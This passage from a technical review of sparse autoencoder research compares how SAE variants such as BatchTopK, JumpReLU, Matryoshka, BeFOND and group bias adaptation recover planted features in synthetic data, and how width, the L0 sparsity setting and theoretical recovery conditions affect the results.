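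BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off and, for every sample, repeatedly revises a probability for each one. In tests on language-model activations, this made training take 12 to 14 times as long as for a BatchTopK SAE.

When features are crowded, much of BeFOND's success comes from overlapping latents suppressing each other. In 256 dimensions with 4,096 latents, MCC was 0.69 with suppression and 0.28 without any interaction between latents. Random directions would score about 0.26, so BeFOND learned almost nothing without suppression.

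### The same generator at full width

Vafaii and colleagues also gave the learners all 16,384 latents, one for each feature. For these runs, they made one simplification to the benchmark, so that a child's strength no longer depended on its parent's. The table compares these results with their results for 4,096 latents. The rare-feature column gives the F1 score for the least common quarter of the features, and the last column comes from single runs with improved training.

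| Learner | MCC, 4,096 latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | Rare-feature F1, 16,384 | Dead latents, 16,384 | MCC, 16,384, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 | not tested |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.84 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 | not tested |
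| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | not applicable |

For three types, MCC fell when the SAE was wide enough to represent every feature. But the two MCC columns average over different numbers of latents. A narrow SAE needs only 4,096 good matches for a perfect score, and these can be with the easiest features, while the full-width score includes every feature, even the rarest.

Dead latents account for much of the fall. Nearly half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were dead. If the dead ones were no better than random directions, the other 8,300 or so had an average cosine of about 0.82. The wide SAE would then have learned about twice as many directions as the narrow one, and more accurately. The same calculation gives 0.79 for the live latents of the Matryoshka SAE but only 0.58 for those of BatchTopK, which must have had other problems.

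Vafaii and colleagues improved all three SAE types by changing how they were trained. For BatchTopK, they always kept each latent's strongest activation in a batch, so that no latent became permanently inactive. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, they periodically restarted inactive latents in directions that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They also adjusted L0 and the learning rate. Dead latents fell to between 367 and 504, and MCC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. Most of BeFOND's lead over these SAEs therefore came from how they were trained, not from a fixed limit on what an encoder can learn. BeFOND remained ahead on rare features, with an F1 of 0.95 compared with 0.85 for the best improved SAE.

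Matching pursuit was below average at 4,096 latents but the best of the ordinary types at 16,384. This is consistent with its weakness at the smaller width coming partly from the features it had no latents for. The runs may have used different values of L0, though, which would confound the comparison.

The dead latents are also a problem for Conjecture's first method of choosing a width. Someone using it who saw 8,092 dead latents would conclude that the SAE was about twice as wide as it should be, even though its width was exactly right. Latents can be dead because the SAE has too many of them or because training failed to make use of them.

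These scores are much higher than those of Choi and colleagues, whose BatchTopK and matching-pursuit SAEs reached only about 0.3 with 12,288 features and similarly unequal frequencies. Those SAEs were trained on a million samples, while the SynthSAEBench runs used about 200 million. The benchmark also has fewer active features, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the comparison supports the suspicion that the earlier SAEs had too little training.

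On a real network, extra width also seems to help some learners more than others. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with between 16,384 and 524,288 latents. Over this range, scores on a test of targeted edits rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for BeFOND, from 0.73 to 0.75 for BatchTopK and from 0.73 to 0.74 for Matryoshka. The test doesn't compare learned directions with true features, so it can't show whether the added latents match new features.

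### Looking for a sharp rise

Vafaii and colleagues repeated the 4,096-latent experiment in six different dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed. These are the average MCC scores over three runs:

| Learner | d = 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
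| JumpReLU | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BeFOND | above 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The L1 rule's figure of 420 dimensions lies between the second and third columns. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all score worse below it. JumpReLU's curve looks most like a threshold because it is flat from 512 dimensions upwards, but its score falls by only 0.03 at 384 dimensions, then by 0.15 at 256, where about 30% of the latents were dead. The ReLU and matching-pursuit scores hardly change. A common limit on sparse coding should have affected them too, so the rule doesn't mark a transition for SAEs in general.

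More dimensions did not always help. BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored lower at 1,536 dimensions than at 768, although the features interfere less at 1,536. They also had about four to five times as many dead latents at 1,536, which again suggests that the problem is in training.

The results for different amounts of training data don't show a sharp rise either. In a full-width run, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates, or about two million samples. Versions with ordinary gradients had not reached that score after 100,000 updates. BeFOND's best run ended at 0.90 after 182 million samples, so going from 0.50 to 0.90 took about 90 times as much data as reaching 0.50.

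Two points from separate runs can't rule out a jump between them. Vafaii and colleagues also plot full recovery curves, but these are a poor test for a transition. The horizontal scale changes at 10 million and 50 million samples, which alters the apparent slope, and the curves for the ordinary SAEs join results from separate runs. More samples also mean more training, so the effects of data and optimisation are hard to separate.

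The curves start at two million samples, or about 120 per feature, which is too many to show the predicted thresholds. Message passing should begin to learn at 21 samples per feature. The features' unequal frequencies would also blur any threshold.

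## What happens when the sparsity setting is wrong

An experimenter has to guess the SAE's L0 as well as its width, and that L0 may differ from k, the average number of features active in the data. In *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on the same data, varying only L0. The SAEs learned wrong directions both when L0 was too low and when it was too high.

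### Failures without superposition

The smaller model has five perpendicular features, with two active on average. Feature 0 is correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included a component of feature 0, which was positive when the correlation was 0.4 and negative when it was −0.4. The mixing got worse as L0 fell to 1.7, and below that the latents barely resembled the features.

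The larger model had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. The SAEs had 50 latents and were trained on 15 million samples.

| SAE's L0 | Learned directions |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features, exactly |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others are mixtures |

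This is an easy problem by both measures. The counting threshold is 1.12 samples per feature, or about 56 samples, and the L1 rule requires 33 of the 100 dimensions. The features also fit into the available dimensions without overlapping, so there is no superposition. The same type of SAE succeeded at an L0 of 11, so the failures at 5 and 18 must come from the L0 setting.

Superposition makes an SAE more sensitive to a low L0. When the five features of the small model overlapped slightly, an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE so badly that the researchers used 1.9 instead to show the mixing.

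### Why too few active latents lead to mixing

An SAE with too few *active* latents mixes correlated features, even if it has a latent for every feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already described how the same mixing happens in SAEs with too few latents in total.

*Sparse but Wrong* includes an example with two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). Feature 1 is active alone in 40% of samples, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest, so their correlation is about 0.4. The SAE has two latents but can fire only one per sample.

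With the true directions, the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) exactly but can reproduce only one of the two features in (1, 1), which leaves a squared error of 1. If the first latent tilts 34 degrees towards feature 2, to (0.83, 0.55), the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) less accurately, as (0.69, 0.46), but (1, 1) much more accurately, as (1.15, 0.77).

| Active features | Share of samples | Squared error, true directions | Squared error, tilted latent |
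|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The tilted latent cuts the loss by more than half.

The example is a little artificial because feature 2 never fires alone, so latents along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) could reconstruct every sample perfectly with only one latent active at a time. But tilting also helps when both features sometimes fire alone. If each does so in 20% of samples and both fire together in 30%, the true directions give an average error of 0.30, and tilting one latent by 36 degrees lowers it to 0.08. If the SAE could fire two latents when both features are active, the true directions would give no error and tilting would only add error.

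In the 50-feature model, too, mixed directions gave a lower error than correct ones when L0 was too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the correct SAE's L0 to 5 without retraining it. It then left out about six of the 11 active features on an average sample, and its squared error was 4.88. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5, which had mixed directions, had an error of 2.73.

This undermines a standard way to compare SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the SAE that reconstructs better at each L0. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion blog post, shows that in the same 50-feature model, the true dictionary scores below the trained SAEs on such a plot when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their latents had almost no relation to the features.

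### Does mixing require correlation?

*Sparse but Wrong* also proves more generally that, for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss if the SAE sometimes leaves out an active feature. If a latent tilts by a small amount ε towards that feature, the error on samples where the feature is left out falls in proportion to ε, while the error on other samples grows only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss, so gradient descent would move away from the true dictionary even if training started there.

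According to this proof, features mix even if they are only sometimes active together. But in the five-feature experiment at an L0 of 1.8, the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero. The proof also implies that positive coefficients always produce a positive tilt, so it can't explain the negative components that appeared when the correlation was negative.

The likely explanation is that the proof leaves out the SAE's learned offsets. As in narrow SAEs, an offset can supply a missing feature's average contribution, so mixing uncorrelated features brings little benefit. If a missing feature A is negatively correlated with feature B, the offset adds too much of A whenever B is active, and a negative component of A in B's latent removes the excess. This accounts for all three results, although the paper doesn't test it by training SAEs without offsets.

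### When too many latents can fire

An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. The true dictionary can reconstruct everything, but so can many wrong ones.

Suppose only one of the two features above is active on each sample. If the SAE uses one latent per sample, only the true directions reconstruct both features exactly. If it uses two, the latents (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) also work, because 1.25 times the first plus 0.75 times the second is (1, 0). A one-layer encoder can compute these activations exactly. Both dictionaries then have zero reconstruction error, so minimizing that error does not favor the true one.

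An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes the effects of a wrong L0 in a model with 20 features, about five of them active. With an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong. With an L0 of 8, most were completely wrong, but without the systematic mixing that appears when L0 is too low. Setting L0 too high did the most damage to rare features, while setting it too low did the most damage to common ones.

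The post also describes a compromise that adds two reconstruction losses, one computed with four active latents and one with eight. With equal weights, some mixing remained. When the loss for eight latents had 20 times the weight, the SAE recovered all the features, even though neither four nor eight was the correct L0. The two losses seem to correct each other's errors, but the right weight might be as hard to guess as the right L0.

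Setting L0 too low early in training can do lasting damage, even if it is corrected later. In *Sparse but Wrong*, some SAEs began with a wrong L0 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11. Those that started too high recovered, but those that started too low kept their mixed directions.

### Finding the right L0 without the true features

On a real network, the experimenter doesn't know k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at many values of L0 and calculating, for each SAE, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that contain a piece of the same common feature point in slightly similar directions. If two latents each have a component of 0.3 along that feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is 0.09 instead of 0. The L0 with the lowest average should therefore have the least mixing.

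In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the researchers represented the same features in only 40 dimensions, the minimum was still close to 11. JumpReLU SAEs needed less tuning, since a wide range of penalties gave an L0 near 11.

The results on language models are less clear. The curve had a distinct minimum for one layer of Llama-3.2-1B but was nearly flat over a wide range for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In both cases it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same point. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that they are too sparse. The probing results support this only modestly, because Chanin's later benchmark study found that probes with 16 latents worked well even on SAEs with poor directions.

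A low average cosine does not prove that the directions are right, because random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would average about 0.017 without matching any features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average cosine mainly to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low.

There may not be a single right L0. On Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, and the best threshold may differ between them.

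### A recovery peak at eight active latents

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also varied L0 on synthetic data in *Position*, a paper arguing that SAEs should find the same features in every training run. They planted 40 features in eight dimensions and activated eight at random in each sample. They then trained TopK SAEs with 40 latents on 50,000 samples, varying the number of active latents from 2 to 16. The average cosine similarity with the true features was highest with eight active latents. It fell steeply with fewer and more gently with more.

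Song and colleagues explain the asymmetry in terms of capacity. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge or ignore some features, while one with too many can still represent all the features but may also learn near-duplicates. They advise anyone unsure of k to choose an L0 1.2 to 1.5 times their best guess.

The peak at eight could reflect the dimension of the data instead of the number of active features, because both are eight. With as many active features as dimensions, almost any eight directions can reconstruct any sample exactly if coefficients can have either sign. The counting threshold is infinite, and the L1 rule would require 26 dimensions. Repeating the sweep in 30 dimensions would distinguish between these explanations.

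The scores also have a high baseline. By a rough estimate, 40 random directions in eight dimensions would have a matched average of about 0.7, so even a large loss of recovery would lower the score only modestly.

Song and colleagues propose choosing L0 by training several SAEs at each value and picking the value at which the SAEs' directions agree best. This may fail when L0 is too low and features are correlated, because particular mixtures of features then lower the loss and all the runs could learn the same ones. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that L0 is too low.

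The two methods suggest different L0s for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Of the values Song and colleagues tested, TopK SAEs agreed best at an L0 of 80, while the decoder cosines in *Sparse but Wrong* suggest about 200. The SAEs differed in type and width, but width is unlikely to explain the gap, because Song and colleagues' SAEs were twice as wide and a wider SAE should need a higher L0.

### Which error is worse

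Both papers conclude that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the stronger evidence because its problem is otherwise easy and the SAE recovers everything at the correct L0. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them intact. The 20-feature model gives a fairer comparison because L0 is off by one in both directions. When L0 was one too low, feature 0 mixed into all the other latents, while an L0 one too high caused only slight damage.

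How far L0 can safely exceed k depends on the experiment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a small network that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions, with fewer than two features active on average. A TopK SAE with an L0 of about 4 still recovered all 22 features in every run, though recovery declined at L0 values of 9 to 13. That SAE had 128 latents, far more than the number of features. In the 20-feature model, which had no spare latents, an L0 of 8 instead of 5 ruined most of the latents. That ratio of L0 to active features is only slightly above the top of the range that Song and colleagues recommend. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the firing rates stated in the post imply about 6.3 active features instead of 5.

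### Recovery curves at a single L0

These results make any recovery curve measured at one sparsity setting hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter raises the number of active features from 5 to 20 but keeps the SAE's L0 at 10. That L0 is twice the correct value when 5 features are active and half the correct value when 20 are. Recovery might peak at 10 active features only because the L0 is correct there.

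The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. *Sparse but Wrong* trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. An SAE this narrow should learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average, and the directions were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11. They still contained some mixing because the SAE was too narrow. A width sweep at a fixed L0 of 11 would make the narrow SAE's results even worse, because that L0 is too high for it.

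Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept L0 at 25 in their dimension sweep on SynthSAEBench. That value suited most of the SAEs at 768 dimensions, but if the best L0 is different in fewer or more dimensions, some of the change in recovery comes from the L0 setting rather than the number of dimensions.

An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so L0 can drift even when the penalty stays the same. The ReLU SAEs trained by Barin-Pacela and colleagues and by Plascencia had codes far denser than the data, so their low plateaus may be due more to the penalties used than to the method.

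For a fair recovery curve, the experimenter would retune L0 at every point by training SAEs at several values around k, then plot the best result and report which L0 produced it. Choi and colleagues came close by keeping the best of three L0 values. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, SynthSAEBench has a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. Starting above the target L0 would be safer, since SAEs that start too sparse may not recover.

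Choosing the L0 that best recovers the planted dictionary shows how well a type of SAE can do. Someone without the true features could instead choose L0 by decoder cosines or agreement between runs. The gap between the two recovery curves would measure how much worse the SAE does when k is unknown.

A plateau that remains after retuning is much better evidence against the method. Korznikov and colleagues used the correct L0, and three of their four SAE types still failed on equally common features. They reported results only for that value, though, so a slightly higher L0 might have worked better.

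## Cases where recovery succeeds: very sparse data and bias adaptation

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set out to prove when an SAE recovers a planted dictionary. One covers data in which almost no sample has more than one active feature. The other allows a few active features per sample, but its guarantee requires far more latents than features. The experiments in which SAEs failed met neither set of conditions.

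### Right directions, wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. It has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and each latent uses the same direction to encode and decode. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the planted directions. An SAE that has learned these directions encodes a sample x as z = ReLU(Fᵀx), so each latent's value is the dot product of x with its direction, with negative values set to zero.

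Their first theorem presents this SAE as a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the best weights without training. It applies when features that share dimensions form regular shapes, such as two opposite directions on a line or three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane.

Even with these weights, the code can be wrong. In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features nearly cancel, so the sample is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, originally the strongest, now has a smaller coefficient than the first. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. In their other example, the directions are 120 degrees apart and coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features vanish.

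We can learn little about SAEs in particular from these examples, because three features are active in two dimensions, so k exceeds d and no method could recover the code. In the first example, true coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would give the same sample. The directions are also correct in both examples, so MMCS would be a perfect 1.

The theorem is also too broad. It covers any width of at least three, but with four or more latents, the true directions don't minimise the reconstruction error. Four latents along the positive and negative coordinate axes reconstruct every two-dimensional sample exactly, whereas the true directions in the 120-degree example leave a quarter of the sample's squared length unexplained. The proof only checks a condition for a zero gradient, which doesn't guarantee a minimum.

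### Data with one active feature per sample

The second theorem is that the true dictionary becomes optimal as S, the probability that a feature is inactive, approaches 1. In this limit, samples with several active features become negligible compared with samples that have just one.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with coefficient a. Its latent gets the value a, and every other latent gets a times the cosine between its direction and f₁. If all of these cosines are zero or negative, the ReLU sets the other latents to zero. The code and the reconstruction are then exact, and the loss is zero.

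This argument requires that no two planted directions have a positive cosine, a condition Cui and colleagues call non-positive interference. A positive cosine would cause false activations, although they note that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can sometimes remove these and still recover the features.

Non-positive interference is a strong assumption. By a standard result in geometry, at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative, so the theorem can apply only to dictionaries at most twice overcomplete. A random dictionary violates the assumption, since about half of its pairs have a positive cosine.

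According to a third theorem, the solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, if the SAE has exactly m latents. A two-dimensional example contradicts this. If four features lie along the positive and negative axes, and the SAE's four latents lie along the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, the SAE reconstructs every sample exactly, but none of its latents matches a feature. Tang and colleagues had already described such wrong dictionaries with zero error. An L1 penalty, which the analysis leaves out, would favour the true dictionary here, because a feature with coefficient 1 needs activations totalling 1.41 in the rotated dictionary and only 1 in the true one.

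The required sparsity is also much higher than in the other experiments. With 200 features and S = 0.99, two features are active on average, and only about 31% of the samples with any active feature have exactly one. Raising that share to 99% requires S to be about 0.9999. Samples with a single active feature were very rare in Plascencia's data.

Recovery from such sparse data hardly needs an SAE. Without noise, every sample with one active feature is a multiple of a planted direction, so scaling these samples to length 1 reveals the dictionary. With 200 equally common features, about 1,700 such samples give a 95% chance of seeing every feature at least once.

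Cui and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity with 200 features in 20 dimensions and ReLU SAEs with 200 latents. The feature directions came from a small network trained to pass the features through 20 dimensions, as in Elhage and colleagues' work. As the sparsity S rose, the average number of true features that activated each latent fell clearly. This agrees with the theory, but 200 features in 20 dimensions violate its assumption unless the small network dropped most of them. The score also counts features per latent instead of comparing directions, so it doesn't show how much of the dictionary the SAEs found.

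### Reweighting the reconstruction error

For data that are not extremely sparse, Cui and colleagues propose a change to the loss. Let e be the difference between the true code and the SAE's code. The error that matters for recovery is ‖e‖², but with the true directions the training loss measures only ‖Fe‖², the part of the error that changes the sample. The difference between the two is

‖Fe‖² − ‖e‖² = eᵀ(FᵀF − I)e.

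In the shrinking example, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8). Its squared length is 1.28, but the two errors cancel in the sample, so the loss is zero.

The reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each data dimension by that dimension's weight before squaring it. Dimensions that many features share should get smaller weights, because errors there are more likely to reflect interference. An experimenter who doesn't know F can't identify these dimensions, so the method uses each dimension's variance as its weight, on the assumption that higher variance indicates less sharing.

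In the same synthetic setting, the reweighted SAE's codes were closer to the true codes than the ordinary SAE's were when the features were not very sparse. The advantage was larger when only the active features were compared. The two SAEs reconstructed the samples about equally well.

Reweighting can't solve the underlying problem, though. In the shrinking example, the reconstruction error is zero in both dimensions and stays zero with any weights. Whenever m exceeds d, some errors in the code leave the sample unchanged, so no weighting of its dimensions can reveal them. The improvement must come from how the weights affect which imperfect solution training reaches.

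On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. This gain is weak evidence that the learned directions are closer to the true ones, because partly random SAEs do nearly as well as fully trained ones on a similar score.

### Matching how often a latent fires

A latent that has learned a feature fires when the feature is present, so its firing rate r equals the feature's frequency f. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) asked whether, conversely, a latent held at firing rate r during training will learn a feature with a frequency of about r.

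The true features were random directions, and each sample activated three of them, all with the same coefficient. Within each SAE, training adjusted the latents' biases to make every latent meet the same target activation rate. A feature counted as recovered if the angle between it and some latent was at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features, so one latent couldn't count for two features.

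With 128 features and 512 latents, a wide range of rates above f worked, at least when there were more than about 11 dimensions. With 65,536 features, about 262,000 latents and fewer than 256 dimensions, recovery was high only in a narrow band of rates. Chen and colleagues call this effect neuron resonance. Apart from logarithmic factors, they give the band as

f ≲ r ≲ min(√f, df).

For the 128 features, f is 2.3%, and the upper limit is about 15% in seven or more dimensions. For the 65,536 features in 64 dimensions, f is 0.0046%, and the limit is 0.29%.

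These problems are easier than their ratios of features to dimensions suggest, because few features are active at once. By the L1 rule, the smaller dictionary needs only 23 dimensions and the larger one 60. L1 coding with the true dictionary should therefore work even at several hundred features per dimension, far above the ratios at which other SAEs failed with 20 or 60 active features.

The theory explains the upper limit through the training updates. Each update moves a latent towards a weighted sum of the samples on which it fires. The samples that contain its feature all pull in the same direction, while the rest pull in many directions and partly cancel. Let c be the latent's cosine with its feature. Leaving out noise and logarithmic factors, one update gives

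1/c_new ≤ 1 + (r/(fd)) × (1/c_old).

When d = 100, f = 1% and the starting cosine is 0.1, a firing rate of r = 2% gives a guaranteed cosine of at least 0.83 after one update and 0.98 after two. At r = 10%, the bound guarantees 0.5 and then 0.83, and the guaranteed cosine never rises above 0.90. Once r reaches df, which is 100% here, the bound guarantees no lasting progress. The firing rate can also be too low, because a latent that fires much less often than its feature appears misses most of the samples it could learn from.

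### Group bias adaptation

In a real network the feature frequencies are unknown and very unequal, so no single firing rate suits every feature. Group bias adaptation (GBA) therefore uses a range of rates.

1. Divide the latents into groups, ten by default, and give each group a target rate. The targets fall by a constant factor from one group to the next, for example from 50% to 0.1%.
2. Train the directions and output scales by gradient descent on the reconstruction error alone, with the offsets held fixed.
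3. Meanwhile, record how often each latent fires and the largest input it receives, offset included.
4. After a set number of samples, adjust the offsets. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its offset in proportion to its own largest input. If it hardly ever fires, raise its offset in proportion to the average largest input in its group.
5. Keep every offset between −1 and 0, clear the records and return to step 2.

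Training was smooth, for example, with a constant of proportionality of 0.01 and offsets that changed once every 50 gradient updates. The target is a ceiling, because the algorithm adjusts a latent only if it fires more often than its target or almost never. The method needs neither an L1 penalty nor a TopK limit.

The groups help when some features occur more often than others. Chen and colleagues planted 384 features in 100 dimensions and made half of them rarer than the other half. A version with four groups recovered clearly more features than a version with a single target rate once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones.

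### Samples with 3 or 20 active features

A harder test used 128 features in 42 dimensions and SAEs with 8,192 latents. Half the samples had three active features and the other half had 20, so each feature was active in about 9% of samples. The table shows the share of features with at least one latent above each cosine similarity threshold.

| Method | Cosine of 0.8 or more | Cosine of 0.9 or more |
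|---|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active latents | 100% | 98.4% |
| TopK, 30 active latents | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 94.5% | 23.4% |
| GBA, target rates from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, target rates from 0.1% to 1% | 38.3% | 3.9% |

The L1 rule requires 23 dimensions for the samples with three active features and 75 for those with 20. The dense half of the data is therefore harder to learn from, and a learner could get most of its information from the sparse half.

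TopK's failure at 30 and 50 active latents is milder than the last column suggests. At 50, 71% of the features had a best cosine between 0.8 and 0.9, whereas the best of 8,192 random latents would reach only about 0.55. The SAE found nearly all the features but did not learn their directions accurately.

The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues describe its settings of 20, 30 and 50 active latents as reasonable guesses for the average number of active features, but the average is 11.5. A TopK SAE with about 12 active latents might have done as well as GBA. The test also left out BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which can use fewer latents on sparse samples than on dense ones.

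GBA still depends on the range of target rates. With a maximum of 1%, a latent could fire on at most about a ninth of the samples that contained its feature, and GBA recovered only five of the 128 features at a cosine of 0.9, as the frequency band predicts when r is well below f. GBA's practical advantage is that a wide range is safe, while a TopK limit has no equally safe default. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) read this test as evidence that recovery is sensitive to such assumptions, not as a ranking of methods for language models.

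GBA's results on real activations are much less clear-cut. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, only 0.37% of GBA's latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in another training run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than both by most of the measures Chen and colleagues used.

### What the recovery theorem requires

The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm with one group and a fixed offset. The latents' outputs are so small that the latents don't affect each other's training or compete to explain a sample. The planted directions are Gaussian, and each sample has exactly k active features with equal coefficients. Under the conditions below, every feature very probably gets a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as m grows. This takes a fixed number of updates, each using all the data.

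Apart from logarithmic factors and small constants in the exponents, the conditions are:

- **Sparsity:** k is at least 3 and stays fixed as m grows.
- **Firing rate:** r is at least 1/m and at most the smallest of m^(−(1 + 1/k)/2), m^(−2/k) and d/m.
- **Width:** w is at least m × r^(−k).

The minimum is three active features because, with one or two, the lower limit on the firing rate exceeds the upper limit.

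Chen and colleagues say that the band narrows when d falls below √m, and that their experiments match this perfectly. But the threshold approaches √m only as k, the number of active features, grows large. The experiments use k = 3, for which the theorem's formulas give a threshold of ∛m. For 65,536 features that is about 40 dimensions instead of 256, so the agreement is looser than they suggest.

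The width condition arises because at least one randomly initialized latent must, by chance, overlap enough with each feature. A latent with firing rate r fires when its overlap with a sample exceeds a threshold b, which happens for a random sample with probability r, or roughly e^(−b²/2). When a sample has k active features with equal coefficients, each feature contributes 1/√k of its own overlap with the latent. To push the latent over the threshold alone, a feature therefore needs an overlap of √k × b. A random latent has such an overlap with probability of about e^(−kb²/2), or r^k, so each feature needs about r^(−k) latents. At a firing rate of 5%, that is 8,000 latents per feature with three active features and about 10 trillion with ten.

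An experiment with 384 features confirmed that the necessary width rises steeply with k. This fits the earlier suggestion that TopK failed with 60 active features because its latents were initially too weakly linked to any one feature.

### How far the conditions are from the counting threshold

One of the theorem's assumptions implies a minimum number of samples, though the theorem doesn't state one. Among the samples that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any other particular feature must be far below 1/√m. Each feature appears in about kp/m of the p samples, so even one joint appearance makes this share about m/(kp). Therefore p must be far above m^1.5/k, which is √m/k samples per feature.

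The table applies these conditions to three experiments. The required width assumes the highest firing rate the theorem allows, and the last row treats Plascencia's data as if every sample had exactly eight features with equal coefficients.

| Experiment | Active features | Latents used | Latents required | Samples per feature must far exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching, 128 features | 3 | 512 | 2 million | 3.8 |
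| Frequency matching, 65,536 features | 3 | 262,000 | 280 trillion | 85 |
| Plascencia's grid, 256 features, no nesting | 8 | up to 512 | 18 trillion | 2 |

The conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The first two experiments recovered features with only four latents per feature, far below the width the conditions require, so the width actually needed must be much lower.

The gap between the minimum number of samples implied by the theorem and the counting threshold grows with the size of the dictionary. With three active features and at least 33 dimensions, the counting threshold is at most 1.1 samples per feature. The theorem's minimum is about 3 times as high for 128 features and about 80 times as high for 65,536, and it keeps growing as √m. The message-passing threshold is a poor comparison because k/m is not fixed here.

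Plascencia's 1,024 samples per feature are well above the implied minimum, so his failed runs fall outside the theorem because of their width and number of active features. His nested pairs also violate the limit on how often two features can appear together, since a child never appears without its parent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GBA may not separate such features. If the data contain only the samples a + b and a − b, an SAE can reconstruct both perfectly with one latent for each combination and never learn a or b.
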